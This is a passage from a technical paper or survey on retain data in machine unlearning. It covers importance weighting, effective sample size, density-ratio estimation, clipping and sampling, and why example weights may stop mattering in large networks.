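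P(R) is the share of those neighbours that the rule finds. The test estimates only the first average, E[D | R], which is also the only one the retain loss directly reduces. If the rule misses questions with the same sentence form, training does not protect them and the test omits them. Adding more test questions by the same rule makes the estimate more precise but gives no information about the neighbours the rule misses.

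Tuning on such a test can make the damage worse. Suppose the rule finds 60% of the neighbours. One setting lowers accuracy by 3 points on those neighbours and 5 points on the others, for an average loss of 3.8 points. A second setting lowers it by 1 point on the neighbours the rule finds and 30 points on the others, for an average loss of 12.6 points. The developer would choose the second setting because its loss on the test is only 1 point. Diamant and colleagues chose their Llama settings partly for high MMLU scores, so those models' MMLU results may overstate how much ability they retained.

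The problem is more obvious when the test reuses the retain examples. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues drew their similar images from the data the network trained on after the reset. The baseline lost 0.31 points on those images but 2.58 points on new ones. Ko and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as retain data for three of their methods. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with all three, in one case from 56.0% to 60.7%, while MT-Bench scores fell.

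New questions written by the same rule would reveal this kind of memorisation, but not damage to material the rule left out. Detecting that damage requires a test built on a different principle. SUITE partly does this by testing five tiers of topics that never appear in its training data. If the retain set uses topical neighbours, the test could include questions that resemble the forget set only in form, questions in another language, and retain questions placed beside forget questions.

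An automated search like Ko and colleagues' can also find failures that nobody thought to look for, but those failures are no longer an independent test once they enter the retain set. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with gradient ascent and random answers and added 600 questions found by the search to its retain set, along with 100 nearby questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. The average score on the 600 questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. A new search then found another set of questions, 87% of which received the lowest score. After two more rounds, that share was 92%.

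A developer could use the search to find which kinds of question the model fails on, then write new questions of each kind without first checking the model's answers. The failure rate on those new questions would measure how serious each weakness is. A separate random sample of users' questions would show how often users are likely to encounter each one.

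## How large weights and missing data defeat importance weighting

A developer who knows which neighbours unlearning is likely to damage can give them more weight in the retain loss. This works best when the retain pool already contains many of them. But neighbours are usually rare in general text, so they need large weights, and the retain loss then depends heavily on a few examples.

### Ten neighbours with a weight of 200

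Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains ten neighbours, and the developer wants neighbours to make up 20% of the target distribution. Each neighbour gets a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200, and every other example about 0.8.

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights average 1, so in a large sample their sum is about n, and the sum of their squares is about n times the mean squared weight. This gives

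$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n^2}{n\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}$$

Here the mean squared weight is 0.001 × 200² + 0.999 × 0.8², or about 40.6, so the effective sample size is about 246. An estimate of average performance from the weighted pool is about as precise as one from 246 examples drawn directly from the target.

That figure overstates how well the pool covers the neighbours. A sample of 246 from the target would contain about 49 neighbours, but the pool has only ten. If the model answers half of the questions of each kind correctly, the standard error of its accuracy on ten neighbours is 16 points. Neighbours are a fifth of the weighted average, so they contribute 3.2 points to its standard error, while the other 9,990 examples contribute only 0.4. Raising the weight doesn't add neighbours. If the developer wants neighbours to be half of the target, each gets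 a weight of 500, and the effective sample size falls to 40.

Large weights also disrupt training. With batches of 32 random examples, 97% of batches contain no neighbour. In most of the others, a single neighbour carries about 89% of the batch's weight, so the updates vary greatly from batch to batch. Drawing examples in proportion to their weights makes the updates more even, because an average batch then has about six neighbours. But each of the ten neighbours then appears about 200 times in every 10,000 draws, and a network can memorise ten answers after far fewer repetitions. De Min and colleagues attributed their small gain on Waterbirds to this kind of overfitting, since only about six examples of the affected group remained.

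Effective sample size describes the precision of an average. It is unclear how well it predicts protection during unlearning. Ten neighbours might protect hundreds of others if the network processes them all in the same way, or they might protect only themselves. An experiment could settle this by fixing the neighbours' share of the retain loss at 20% and varying how many different neighbours contribute to it.

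### What the error bounds guarantee

The mean squared weight also determines how far a weighted average can mislead. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, considered a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than M. For a single fixed model h, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

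where R(h) is the true average loss on the target and R̂_w(h) is the weighted average loss on the n pool examples. For the pool with ten neighbours and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to about 0.20. If the pool already matched the target and every weight were 1, they would add up to about 0.025. So the guarantee is eight times looser, even though the pool is the same size.

The bound is looser for a trained model, because training chooses the model based on the data. The bound must therefore cover every model that training could have chosen. For a finite set of models, this adds the logarithm of their number to log(1/δ) in both terms. For a large language model, that makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice, but it still shows which property of the weights matters.

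Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the set of possible models includes one that is wrong on every input, then under a mild condition that this example meets, the weighted loss of some model is off by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]-1}{4n}}$$

which is about 0.03 here. The proof guarantees this only with a small fixed probability, about 1 in 840, so it is much weaker than the upper bound. But it does mean that a cleverer analysis can't make the mean squared weight irrelevant.

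A huge maximum weight can be harmless. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with the same spread and means only 0.05 apart. The ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail, but inputs that far out are extremely rare under both distributions. The mean squared weight is about 1.0025, so 10,000 weighted examples are worth about 9,975 unweighted ones.

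The spread of the pool matters more than this small shift. In one simulation, Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier on two clusters and tested it on two others that partly overlapped them. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the test clusters, weighting worked. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training examples. For normal distributions, the mean squared weight becomes infinite once the pool's standard deviation falls to about 71% of the target's. This is a reason to start from a broad pool even if the developer plans to reweight it, because weights can narrow a broad pool much more easily than they can widen a narrow one.

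### How small differences add up

Texts differ in many ways at once, and small differences multiply. Take a feature that is normally distributed with variance 1, and suppose its mean is 0 in the pool and 0.3 in the target. The weight is w(x) = exp(0.3x − 0.3²/2), and its mean square over the pool is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = e^{-0.3^2}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{0.6x}\big] = e^{-0.09}\,e^{0.18} = e^{0.09} \approx 1.09$$

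This shift is hard to notice: someone guessing which distribution a single value of the feature came from would be right about 56% of the time. But with 100 independent features shifted by the same amount, the mean squared weights multiply to e⁹, or about 8,100, so a pool of 10,000 has an effective sample size of about 1.2.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that calculations based on variance are often too pessimistic. They proved that weighting needs a sample of roughly

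$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

provided that the logarithm of the weight, for inputs drawn from the target, stays close to its average. A much smaller sample will probably fail for at least some functions, and a much larger one will succeed. In the example, the KL divergence is 100 × 0.3²/2 = 4.5, so the formula gives about 90 examples instead of thousands. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the difference: a few enormous weights can dominate the mean square, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights and so dampens them. The exponential of the KL divergence is never larger than the mean squared weight and can be far smaller.

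Ninety examples would be much too few here, because the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3, so a typical deviation changes the weight by a factor of 20. About 24% of the target distribution consists of inputs so rare in the pool that 10,000 draws would produce, on average, only one of them, and that one example would have to represent about a quarter of what the developer wants to protect. Reducing the share to 1% would take about 20 million examples. Real features of text are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the number of examples needed can grow.

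The KL formula is even more misleading for the pool with ten neighbours. The divergence is about 0.88, so the formula gives a required sample of two or three examples, which would almost never include a neighbour. The condition fails because the weights take two very different values, 0.8 and 200. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which uses only the part of the target that lies in the event. For the neighbours alone, it gives e^{log 1000} = 1,000 examples, the number of draws needed to get one neighbour on average. A developer should therefore calculate the required sample separately for each group that matters, since a figure for the whole target may not reveal that a group has almost no data.

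### When the two samples barely overlap

These calculations assume the developer knows the weights exactly. For text, the developer usually has to estimate them with a classifier trained to separate target examples from pool examples, and the estimates are least accurate where the two samples overlap little.

A classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the density ratio, because its training loss barely changes once the log-odds are large. If the classifier gives a target example log-odds of 10 in favour of the target, the logistic loss on that example is 0.000045. Raising the log-odds to 15 lowers the loss to 0.0000003, an improvement too small to affect training much, but it multiplies the estimated weight by e⁵, or about 148.

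Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared once the KL divergence passed about 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). They demonstrated it with two normal distributions, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the correct form and only one parameter to learn, but with 10,000 samples its estimate was still far from the truth. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The divergence in that example is only about 13 nats, so the problem can also occur below 20.

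Users' questions and encyclopaedia passages could easily be further apart than this, because the KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a text. If each token contributed half a nat, the divergence for a 50-token question would be 25 nats. Much of that would come from differences in style, which the developer doesn't care about.

Rhodes and colleagues get across the gap in small steps. They create a chain of intermediate datasets between the target p₀ and the pool p_m, estimate the ratio between each dataset and the next, and multiply the results:

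$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

Each step compares two similar datasets, so the classifier can't separate them easily and has to learn the ratio properly. For discrete data, each intermediate example combines some components of a target example with the remaining components of a pool example. The method accurately estimated mutual information, a related quantity, at values above 30 nats. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) addresses the same problem with a multi-class classifier.

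It is unclear how well this would work for retain data. A text that is half question and half encyclopaedia passage is unlike anything in either sample, but classifiers trained on such mixtures would be applied to ordinary passages. A simpler option is to sort texts by subject and calculate one weight per subject, as De Min and colleagues did with known groups. This ignores differences within a subject, but a developer can estimate the shares of a few dozen subjects far more reliably than a ratio for every possible text.

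Kong and Alfeld avoided the hard case, since their two datasets differ by only a few deletions. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theoretical work on weighting also assumes an easier case, in which the ratio has an upper limit or is already known exactly. Even with a perfect estimate of the ratio, the developer in the first example would still have to put a weight of 200 on ten neighbours.

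### Clipping, flattening and normalising

Developers often reduce large weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power below one, such as a half. Developers can also mix the intended target with the pool, and an even mix halves the amount by which a weight exceeds one. The table shows the effect of each method on the pool of 10,000 examples with ten neighbours.

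| Weights | Weight of each neighbour | Neighbours' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full importance weights | 200 | 20% | 246 |
| Even mix of target and pool | 100.5 | 10% | 917 |
| Clipped at 50 | 50 | 5.9% | 2,300 |
| Square root | 14.1 | 1.6% | 8,250 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The effective sample size rises because the neighbours count for less, and all five rows contain the same ten neighbours. If u(x) is the altered weight and ℓ(x) the loss, the weighted average is now wrong by

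$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w(x)-u(x))\,\ell(x)\big]$$

however large the sample. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on neighbours to 0.4 and leaves it at zero elsewhere. The true average loss on the target is 0.08. With weights clipped at 50, the estimate is 0.02, and training has a quarter of the intended incentive to repair the damage.

Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on why the weights are large. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. Clipping a weight of 200 therefore discards real information if the developer has counted the neighbours and knows the weight is correct, but it is sensible if the weight came from an overconfident classifier.

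A more successful method sorts examples by weight, divides them into equal-sized bands and gives each example the average weight of its band, with the number of bands chosen by cross-validation. The classifier learned faster with these weights than with the original ones. But very rare neighbours would gain little. If each band holds 1% of the pool, the ten neighbours share theirs with 90 other examples, and their weight drops from 200 to about 21.

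*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) presents flattening, or tempering, as the alternative to collecting more data. The developer brings the target closer to the pool until the available sample is large enough. Block and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they flattened a model's output probabilities. They prove that flattening can distort the retained distribution more when that distribution has low entropy.

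Normalising divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the sample, so no weight can exceed 1. Over a large sample this changes little. Cortes and colleagues prove that normalised and ordinary weights are then close with high probability, as long as the mean squared weight is finite. But normalising each training batch separately can greatly reduce the influence of rare examples with large weights. In the example with batches of 32, a batch with one neighbour would give it 89% of the weight, but 97% of batches have no neighbour and would give all their weight to other examples. Averaged over batches, the neighbours' share is 2.8% instead of 20%. It is therefore better to normalise once, over the whole pool.

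KARU's rank-based weights avoid these problems, since none exceeds 4 in the setting described earlier. The effective sample size there is 83% of the actual sample size. Xu and colleagues also found that the ranking hardly changed during unlearning, with a rank correlation of 0.998 across training steps, so they did not need to recalculate it. This is good evidence that modest weights are practical. But in a pool with ten neighbours among 10,000 examples, KARU's weights would raise the neighbours' share only from 0.1% to about 0.35%.

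### Weights that set the goal and sampling that reduces noise

A developer can show the model more neighbours without changing how much they count, because the sampling probabilities can differ from the importance weights. The weights define the average loss that training should minimise, and the sampling probabilities determine how noisy each estimate of that average is.

Let g_i be the gradient of the retain loss on pool example i. The weighted gradient that training should follow is

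$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, g_i$$

Suppose each draw picks example i with probability s_i and uses the corrected gradient w_i g_i/(n s_i). Its average is G for any positive probabilities, because the s_i in the denominator cancels the chance of picking the example. Its mean squared size does depend on the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{s_i} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\lVert g_i\rVert\Big)^2$$

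The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when

$$s_i \propto w_i\,\lVert g_i\rVert$$

The least noisy method therefore samples each example in proportion to its weight times the size of its gradient. This is a version of a classical rule for estimating the average of any function, which is to sample in proportion to the function's absolute value times the target density. Chatterjee and Diaconis trace the rule to Kahn and Marshall.

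Suppose the ten neighbours have gradients five times as large as the other examples. The rule then draws neighbours 56% of the time. The correction multiplies each neighbour's gradient by 0.36 and each other gradient by 1.8, so neighbours still have 20% of the weight in the average update. Without the correction, their share would be 56% and the developer would be pursuing a different goal, perhaps intentionally. Maximally interfered retrieval picks the examples most at risk and applies no correction, so it is a form of weighting by damage. KARU's proximity sampling changes the goal in the same way.

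Applying the exact rule would mean computing a gradient for every pool example at every step, so in practice a developer would have to use old or approximate gradient sizes. A retain loss that matches the original model's outputs is also a problem, because all its gradients are zero at the start. Drawing some examples in proportion to their weights alone would solve that. The derivation holds for any retain loss, but whether less noise would noticeably improve unlearning is untested. Better sampling also can't make up for a poor pool, because it reduces the randomness of picking batches from the 10,000 examples but not the randomness that left only ten neighbours among them.

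### Inputs the pool never contains

If the pool has no examples similar to a target input, there are none to upweight. This problem is called support mismatch. The target includes inputs for which q is zero, so the ratio p/q is undefined there.

Effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, does not detect when part of the target is missing from the pool. Suppose neighbours are 20% of the target and the pool of 10,000 examples contains none. Every pool example then has a true weight of 0.8, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 10,000. The average weight reveals the problem because it should be 1, and the shortfall of 0.2 equals the missing share of the target. Normalising the weights would rescale them to 1 and hide the shortfall.

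When the weights are estimated, even the average can look right although the pool is missing some kinds of target text. A classifier might give high weights to the pool texts that most resemble the missing ones, such as passages about the Challenger Deep when the target includes questions about the Challenger shuttle and the pool has nothing on it. It is safer to run the classifier on the target examples. Any that it assigns to the target with near certainty probably have no counterpart in the pool, though a difference in style could produce the same result.

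Without new data, protecting an input missing from the pool relies on the assumption that protection spreads to it from the examples in the pool. The coarser data that Peleg and colleagues compared with SUITE tests this assumption because the word "Challenger" appears only in its forget questions. The original small Llama model correctly answered 70% of harmless questions that shared words with the forget set. After unlearning, accuracy fell to 42% with gradient difference, 56% with RMU, 58% with NPO, and 64% with JensUn and PDU, but stayed at 70% with JensUn++.

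The method therefore affects how far protection spreads. JensUn++ protected these questions without any retain data for them, but the same model lost every correct answer about the shuttle itself, which the coarse data also left out. A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that gaps in the retain pool don't matter. Another reason for caution is Dolgova and Stich's proof that performance on new inputs can suffer even when every retained example is preserved.

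### Writing the missing neighbours

Adding new examples can fix a shortage that reweighting can't. If the developer in the first example writes 490 more neighbours, the pool will contain 500 neighbours among 10,490 examples. The weight needed to give them a 20% share drops from 200 to 4.2, and the effective sample size rises from 246 to about 6,900. The developer has to recalculate the weights for the enlarged pool, because keeping the old weight of 200 would make the neighbours far outweigh everything else.

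The gain is real only if the new examples differ from one another. When k examples have losses with an average correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent examples. With 500 neighbours and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 9.8. Five hundred rewordings of the same few facts may therefore be worth little more than the original ten. In their search for RMU's failures, Ko and colleagues cut 359 valid questions to 75 because so many were similar.

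Written neighbours can work, since SUITE's questions about the shuttle probably helped JensUn++ keep some of that knowledge. Peleg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the tiers of related topics and then checked them by hand. Niu and colleagues generated retain data for one version of GUARD, but only to score the forget examples. They asked GPT-4 for questions with the same format and general topic as the real retain set. To make sure that nothing leaked, they banned the names of forgotten authors and measured each question's similarity to the forget set. These precautions suited their aim, but they steer the generated data away from the closest neighbours.

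A developer can also generate internal representations instead of text. *DISCERN* (2026) does this for image classifiers that have to forget whole classes when the retained images are no longer available. It fits a probability distribution to the original network's representations of each class, then samples artificial representations from it to use as retain data. The samples can fill gaps between the images used to fit the distribution, but they protect a kind of image missing from that set only if the distribution covers it. The artificial representations also go straight into the network's final classifier, so the retain loss on them doesn't measure damage to earlier layers.

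The timing of retain training also matters. Ko and colleagues took a model that had already unlearned harmful requests and fine-tuned it on harmless questions that it had started to get wrong, including ones near the forget set. The average score on these nearby questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5 out of 10 with an answer-fitting loss and to 7.2 with a matching loss, about as good as before unlearning. But the share of harmful answers to the forgotten requests rose from zero to 10% with the answer-fitting loss and to 90% with the matching loss, because no forget loss was active during this repair to suppress them.

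The repeated rounds of search and unlearning described earlier kept the forget loss active, and harmful answers stayed at zero. The share of nearby questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, then rose to 65.2% in the next round and fell to 27.6% in the one after, although the retain set included 100 nearby questions every time. New neighbours should evidently be added to the retain set while the forget loss is active, but even then the protection can be unstable.

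### Filters that remove the neighbours

All retain data, new or existing, needs a check for forbidden material, and this check tends to remove the examples closest to the forget set first. Ko and colleagues generated 1,000 nearby questions from RMU's forget set of biology papers, and only 105 passed their checks for validity and overlap. For the other methods, which used a forget set of 50 plainly harmful examples, 161 of 200 passed. The researchers suggest that fewer passed for RMU because the biology papers contained much harmless text, which overlapped with the harmless questions. A filter that treats everything in the forget set as forbidden will reject ordinary biology for the same reason.

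The filter's overall error rate makes the damage easy to underestimate. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 1% of general text but 90% of neighbours. The pool of 10,000 loses only about 1% of its examples, but that includes nine of its ten neighbours. If the developer tops up the pool with general text, the last neighbour needs a weight of 2,000 to make up 20% of the target, and the effective sample size falls to 25.

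The same problem arises in filtering a model's original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes documents related to biological weapons in two stages. The first stage checks documents against a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% contain too few of them to need further review. A classifier then reviews the rest. Its training examples include general biology documents as well as dangerous ones, so that it learns to tell them apart and wrongly rejects fewer documents. A developer could build a filter for retain data in the same way, using hand-checked neighbours as the examples to keep.

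The filter's mistakes do more harm if the rejected text also serves as forget data. *DETER* (2026), which trains small models to resist learning medical knowledge during their original training, describes this problem. A harmless document that the filter rejects is lost to ordinary training, and if the method also selects it for suppression, the model trains against its content. The experiments did not vary the quality of the classifier, so the size of the effect is unknown. The equivalent mistake in unlearning would be to move every rejected neighbour into the forget set. Raising the weights on the remaining retain data would not correct this.

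## Whether weights change what a large network learns

Weights may make no difference, even when the retain pool has plenty of neighbours and the weights are exactly right. A large network can often fit every training example. Once it does, training has no error left to correct, even on examples with extra weight.

### Cats, dogs and a weight of 256

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They shrank the loss on one class by factors of up to 256 and tracked the share of new images the network labelled as dogs. Early in training, the weights changed that share a lot. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), most weightings gave about the same share as equal weights.

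The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Among networks that shared a weighting but started from different random parameters, 78% agreed on average. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine random starts, which removes some of the noise. Still, the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random start.

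Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of the weights fade when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so an ordinary run would have stopped while the weights still had a clear effect.

Removing some of the images in one class had a lasting effect. The network favoured the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. An L2 penalty on parameter size preserved some of the loss weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

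### Why the effect fades

A model with two parameters shows the mechanism. It must answer "yes" to the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its scores for them are a and b. The loss is exponential, which is how cross-entropy behaves once the answers are right, and the first example has a weight of 200:

$$L = 200\,e^{-a} + e^{-b}$$

Gradient descent from zero with very small steps gives a = log(1 + 200t) and b = log(1 + t), where t is training time.

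| Training time t | Score a | Score b | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| 10¹² | 32.9 | 27.6 | 1.2 |

The weight puts *a* ahead of *b* by at most log 200, or about 5.3. Both *a* and *b* keep growing, so this lead matters less and less. A new input (1, −3) has a score of *a* − 3*b*, so the answer is "yes" until *t* reaches about 12.6 and "no" from then on. With equal weights, the answer is "no" throughout.

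In the limit, the model approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Weights can't move that boundary because a weight of 200 is equivalent to 200 copies of the same example, and copies don't change which examples are nearest (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*).

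This convergence is very slow, though. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that for linear classifiers the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, and that the weights affect its size. It also showed that when no linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights permanently determine part of the solution.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, a class with R times as many examples is learned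 roughly √R times sooner, and weights proportional to one over the square root of the frequency remove the delay without changing the end point.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the loss, not to the size of the network. If the loss in the two-parameter model instead falls as 200/a + 1/b, a/b converges to the cube root of 200, about 5.8. In their tests on networks that fitted all their training images, losses of this kind beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. With early stopping, weights helped under both kinds of loss.

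### When the model can fit every example

A heavier tail would do little for a retain loss that matches the original model's outputs. The targets are probabilities that the model can reach with finite scores, so training does not push the scores to grow forever. Squared error also has finite targets, so the regression theory in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) is a closer comparison.

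In their argument for a linear model, each gradient step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the example weights. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example, so training that drives the error to zero must end there. This end point depends on the starting parameters and the examples but not on the weights, even if the weights change during training, as in group DRO. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks.

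An L2 penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting point can make the weights affect what the network learns. When the input vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, an example with weight w moves a fraction w/(w + μ) of the way from its starting prediction to its target, where μ is the strength of the penalty. For examples with weights 4 and 1, the fractions are 99.8% and 99.0% when μ = 0.01, and 80% and 50% when μ = 1. The weights make a noticeable difference only when the penalty noticeably worsens the fit. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for wide networks.

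Ge and colleagues' theorem that a correctly specified model doesn't need weights covers the opposite case, where there are far more examples than parameters. It requires the Fisher information matrix of the training data to be invertible, meaning that the data determine every parameter. In linear regression with 100 features, moving the target's mean by a distance of 10 doubles the error bound, so unweighted fitting needs about twice as much data. When the model is correct, their bound for weighted fitting is never lower than the one for unweighted fitting.

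A retain set of a few thousand examples can't determine billions of parameters. For logistic regression with d parameters, Ge and colleagues' guarantee requires at least around d⁴ examples, although they say this threshold may be far too high. Their theorem therefore gives only weak support for equal weights in unlearning, and the argument about fitting every example is more relevant.

### The retain loss close to the original model

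Both theories assume that the model trains on one set of compatible examples. In unlearning, the forget loss conflicts with the retain loss. If the retain loss measures how closely the model matches the original model's outputs, it is already at its minimum when training starts. A short derivation shows how the weights affect training in this setting.

Let π₀ be the original model with parameters θ₀, x the text so far and y the next token. The weighted matching loss is

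$$R_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[w(x)\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Its gradient at θ₀ is

$$\nabla R_w(\theta_0) = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[w(x)\sum_y \pi_0\,\nabla\log\pi_0\Big] = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[w(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_0\Big]=0$$

because probabilities always add up to 1. Every example's gradient is zero, so the first update is the same under any weights.

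Differentiating again gives the curvature. Since ∇² log π = ∇²π/π − (∇ log π)(∇ log π)ᵀ, and the first part also sums to zero, what remains is

$$F_w=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w(x)F(x)\big],\qquad F(x)=\sum_y \pi_0\,(\nabla\log\pi_0)(\nabla\log\pi_0)^\top$$

F(x) is the Fisher information for input x, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the model's output for x. When w = p/q, F_w is the Fisher information averaged over the target distribution. *f-FUM* (2026), a paper on unlearning in models trained across many devices, derives the same kind of curvature for several divergences, each with its own constant factor.

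For a small parameter change δ, the retain loss is therefore about ½δᵀF_wδ. If g is the gradient of the forget loss and F_w has an inverse, the best small change is

$$\delta = -\tfrac{1}{\lambda}F_w^{-1}g$$

λ sets the size of the change and the weights set its direction, so only the weights can move damage away from neighbours.

If F_w has no inverse, some changes δ to the parameters don't affect the outputs on any retain example, at least to first order. The example weights don't determine which changes these are, because δᵀF_wδ is an average of nonnegative terms w(x)δᵀF(x)δ and is zero only if every retain example with a positive weight is unaffected. If the model can forget entirely through such changes, only the choice of examples limits the resulting model. The retain loss then doesn't protect inputs that those examples fail to represent, as in Dolgova and Stich's example, where a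 new input is damaged while a retained one is perfectly preserved.

### Stopping before the weights stop mattering

In the earlier two-parameter example of forgetting, the model had to change either a, which ordinary queries depended on, or b, which neighbours depended on, so the weights decided who suffered. Now add a third parameter that no retain example depends on, and change it by c. The loss becomes

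$$\tfrac12(a+b+c-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1a^2+w_2b^2\right)$$

The minimum is at a = b = 0 and c = 1 for any positive weights, where there is no damage. But gradient descent starts by changing all three parameters equally, and the retain loss then has to move a and b back toward 0. The table shows the damage to neighbours, b²/2, with λ = 1. The frequency weights are 0.98 for ordinary queries and 0.02 for neighbours.

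| Training time | Forgetting completed, frequency weights | Forgetting completed, equal weights | Neighbours' damage, frequency weights | Neighbours' damage, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 26% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 89% | 87% | 0.061 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At time 10, forgetting is nearly complete under both weightings, but damage to the neighbours is about 40 times as high with frequency weights. A developer would conclude that weights matter a great deal if training stopped there, but not at all if it ran 100 times longer. The average retain loss wouldn't help the developer choose when to stop, because it is only 0.002 at time 10 with frequency weights.

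With an answer-fitting loss, the weights can matter from the first step because the original model gets some retain answers wrong. If the network goes on to fit every answer, the weights' effect should fade, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

The two possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Change | If forgetting must damage some retain examples | If the model can forget and keep every retain example |
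|---|---|---|
| Longer training | The weights' effect lasts | The effect grows, then fades |
| Larger λ | Less forgetting, with the damage split between groups as before | Less damage to every group, so the weights matter less |
| Small adapters instead of full training | The weights still matter | The weights start to matter if the adapter can't keep every example |

Adapters are small sets of added parameters that a developer trains while the original model stays frozen. In the three-parameter example, an adapter that couldn't change c would bring back the conflict between a and b. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones, and studies weights in a related case where training changes only a network's last layer. But an adapter for a language model can have millions of parameters, which may be enough to keep a few hundred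 retain answers unchanged.

It isn't clear which column describes real unlearning. Wang, Deng and colleagues treat unlearning as a compromise between the separate minima of the forget and retain losses, which fits the middle column. In SUITE, though, JensUn made the model forget most of the Challenger facts while leaving accuracy on its retain questions almost unchanged, which suggests that a large model can keep a small retain set nearly intact. Large, varied pools that a short run uses only once are probably harder to keep.

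### Evidence from unlearning

Few unlearning experiments change the weights on retain data while keeping the examples the same. Work on reweighting often concerns the forget loss instead. For example, *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) weights the tokens that the model should forget.

KARU's proximity sampling is the best test so far, because it protected neighbours better without changing the retain pool. This suggests that weights matter in practice. But drawing some examples more often can also change which ones a short run includes at all, so the gain may partly come from better coverage.

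The result also comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. On a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model, Xu, Qu and colleagues report that the full KARU method forgot more than its starting method but preserved neighbours slightly less well. With GRPO, the neighbours' scores on Llama were 49.5 for the full method and 52.5 for the starting method. On Qwen they were 46.8 and 49.6. These runs also included KARU's other components, so they don't show whether the sampling helped.

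Other results are mixed. Weighting the retain data slightly improved perplexity in Zhao and colleagues' RapidUn experiments, which trained adapters, while *BalDRO* found negligible benefit from applying DRO to the retain loss. De Min and colleagues' group weights helped even image classifiers retrained from scratch.

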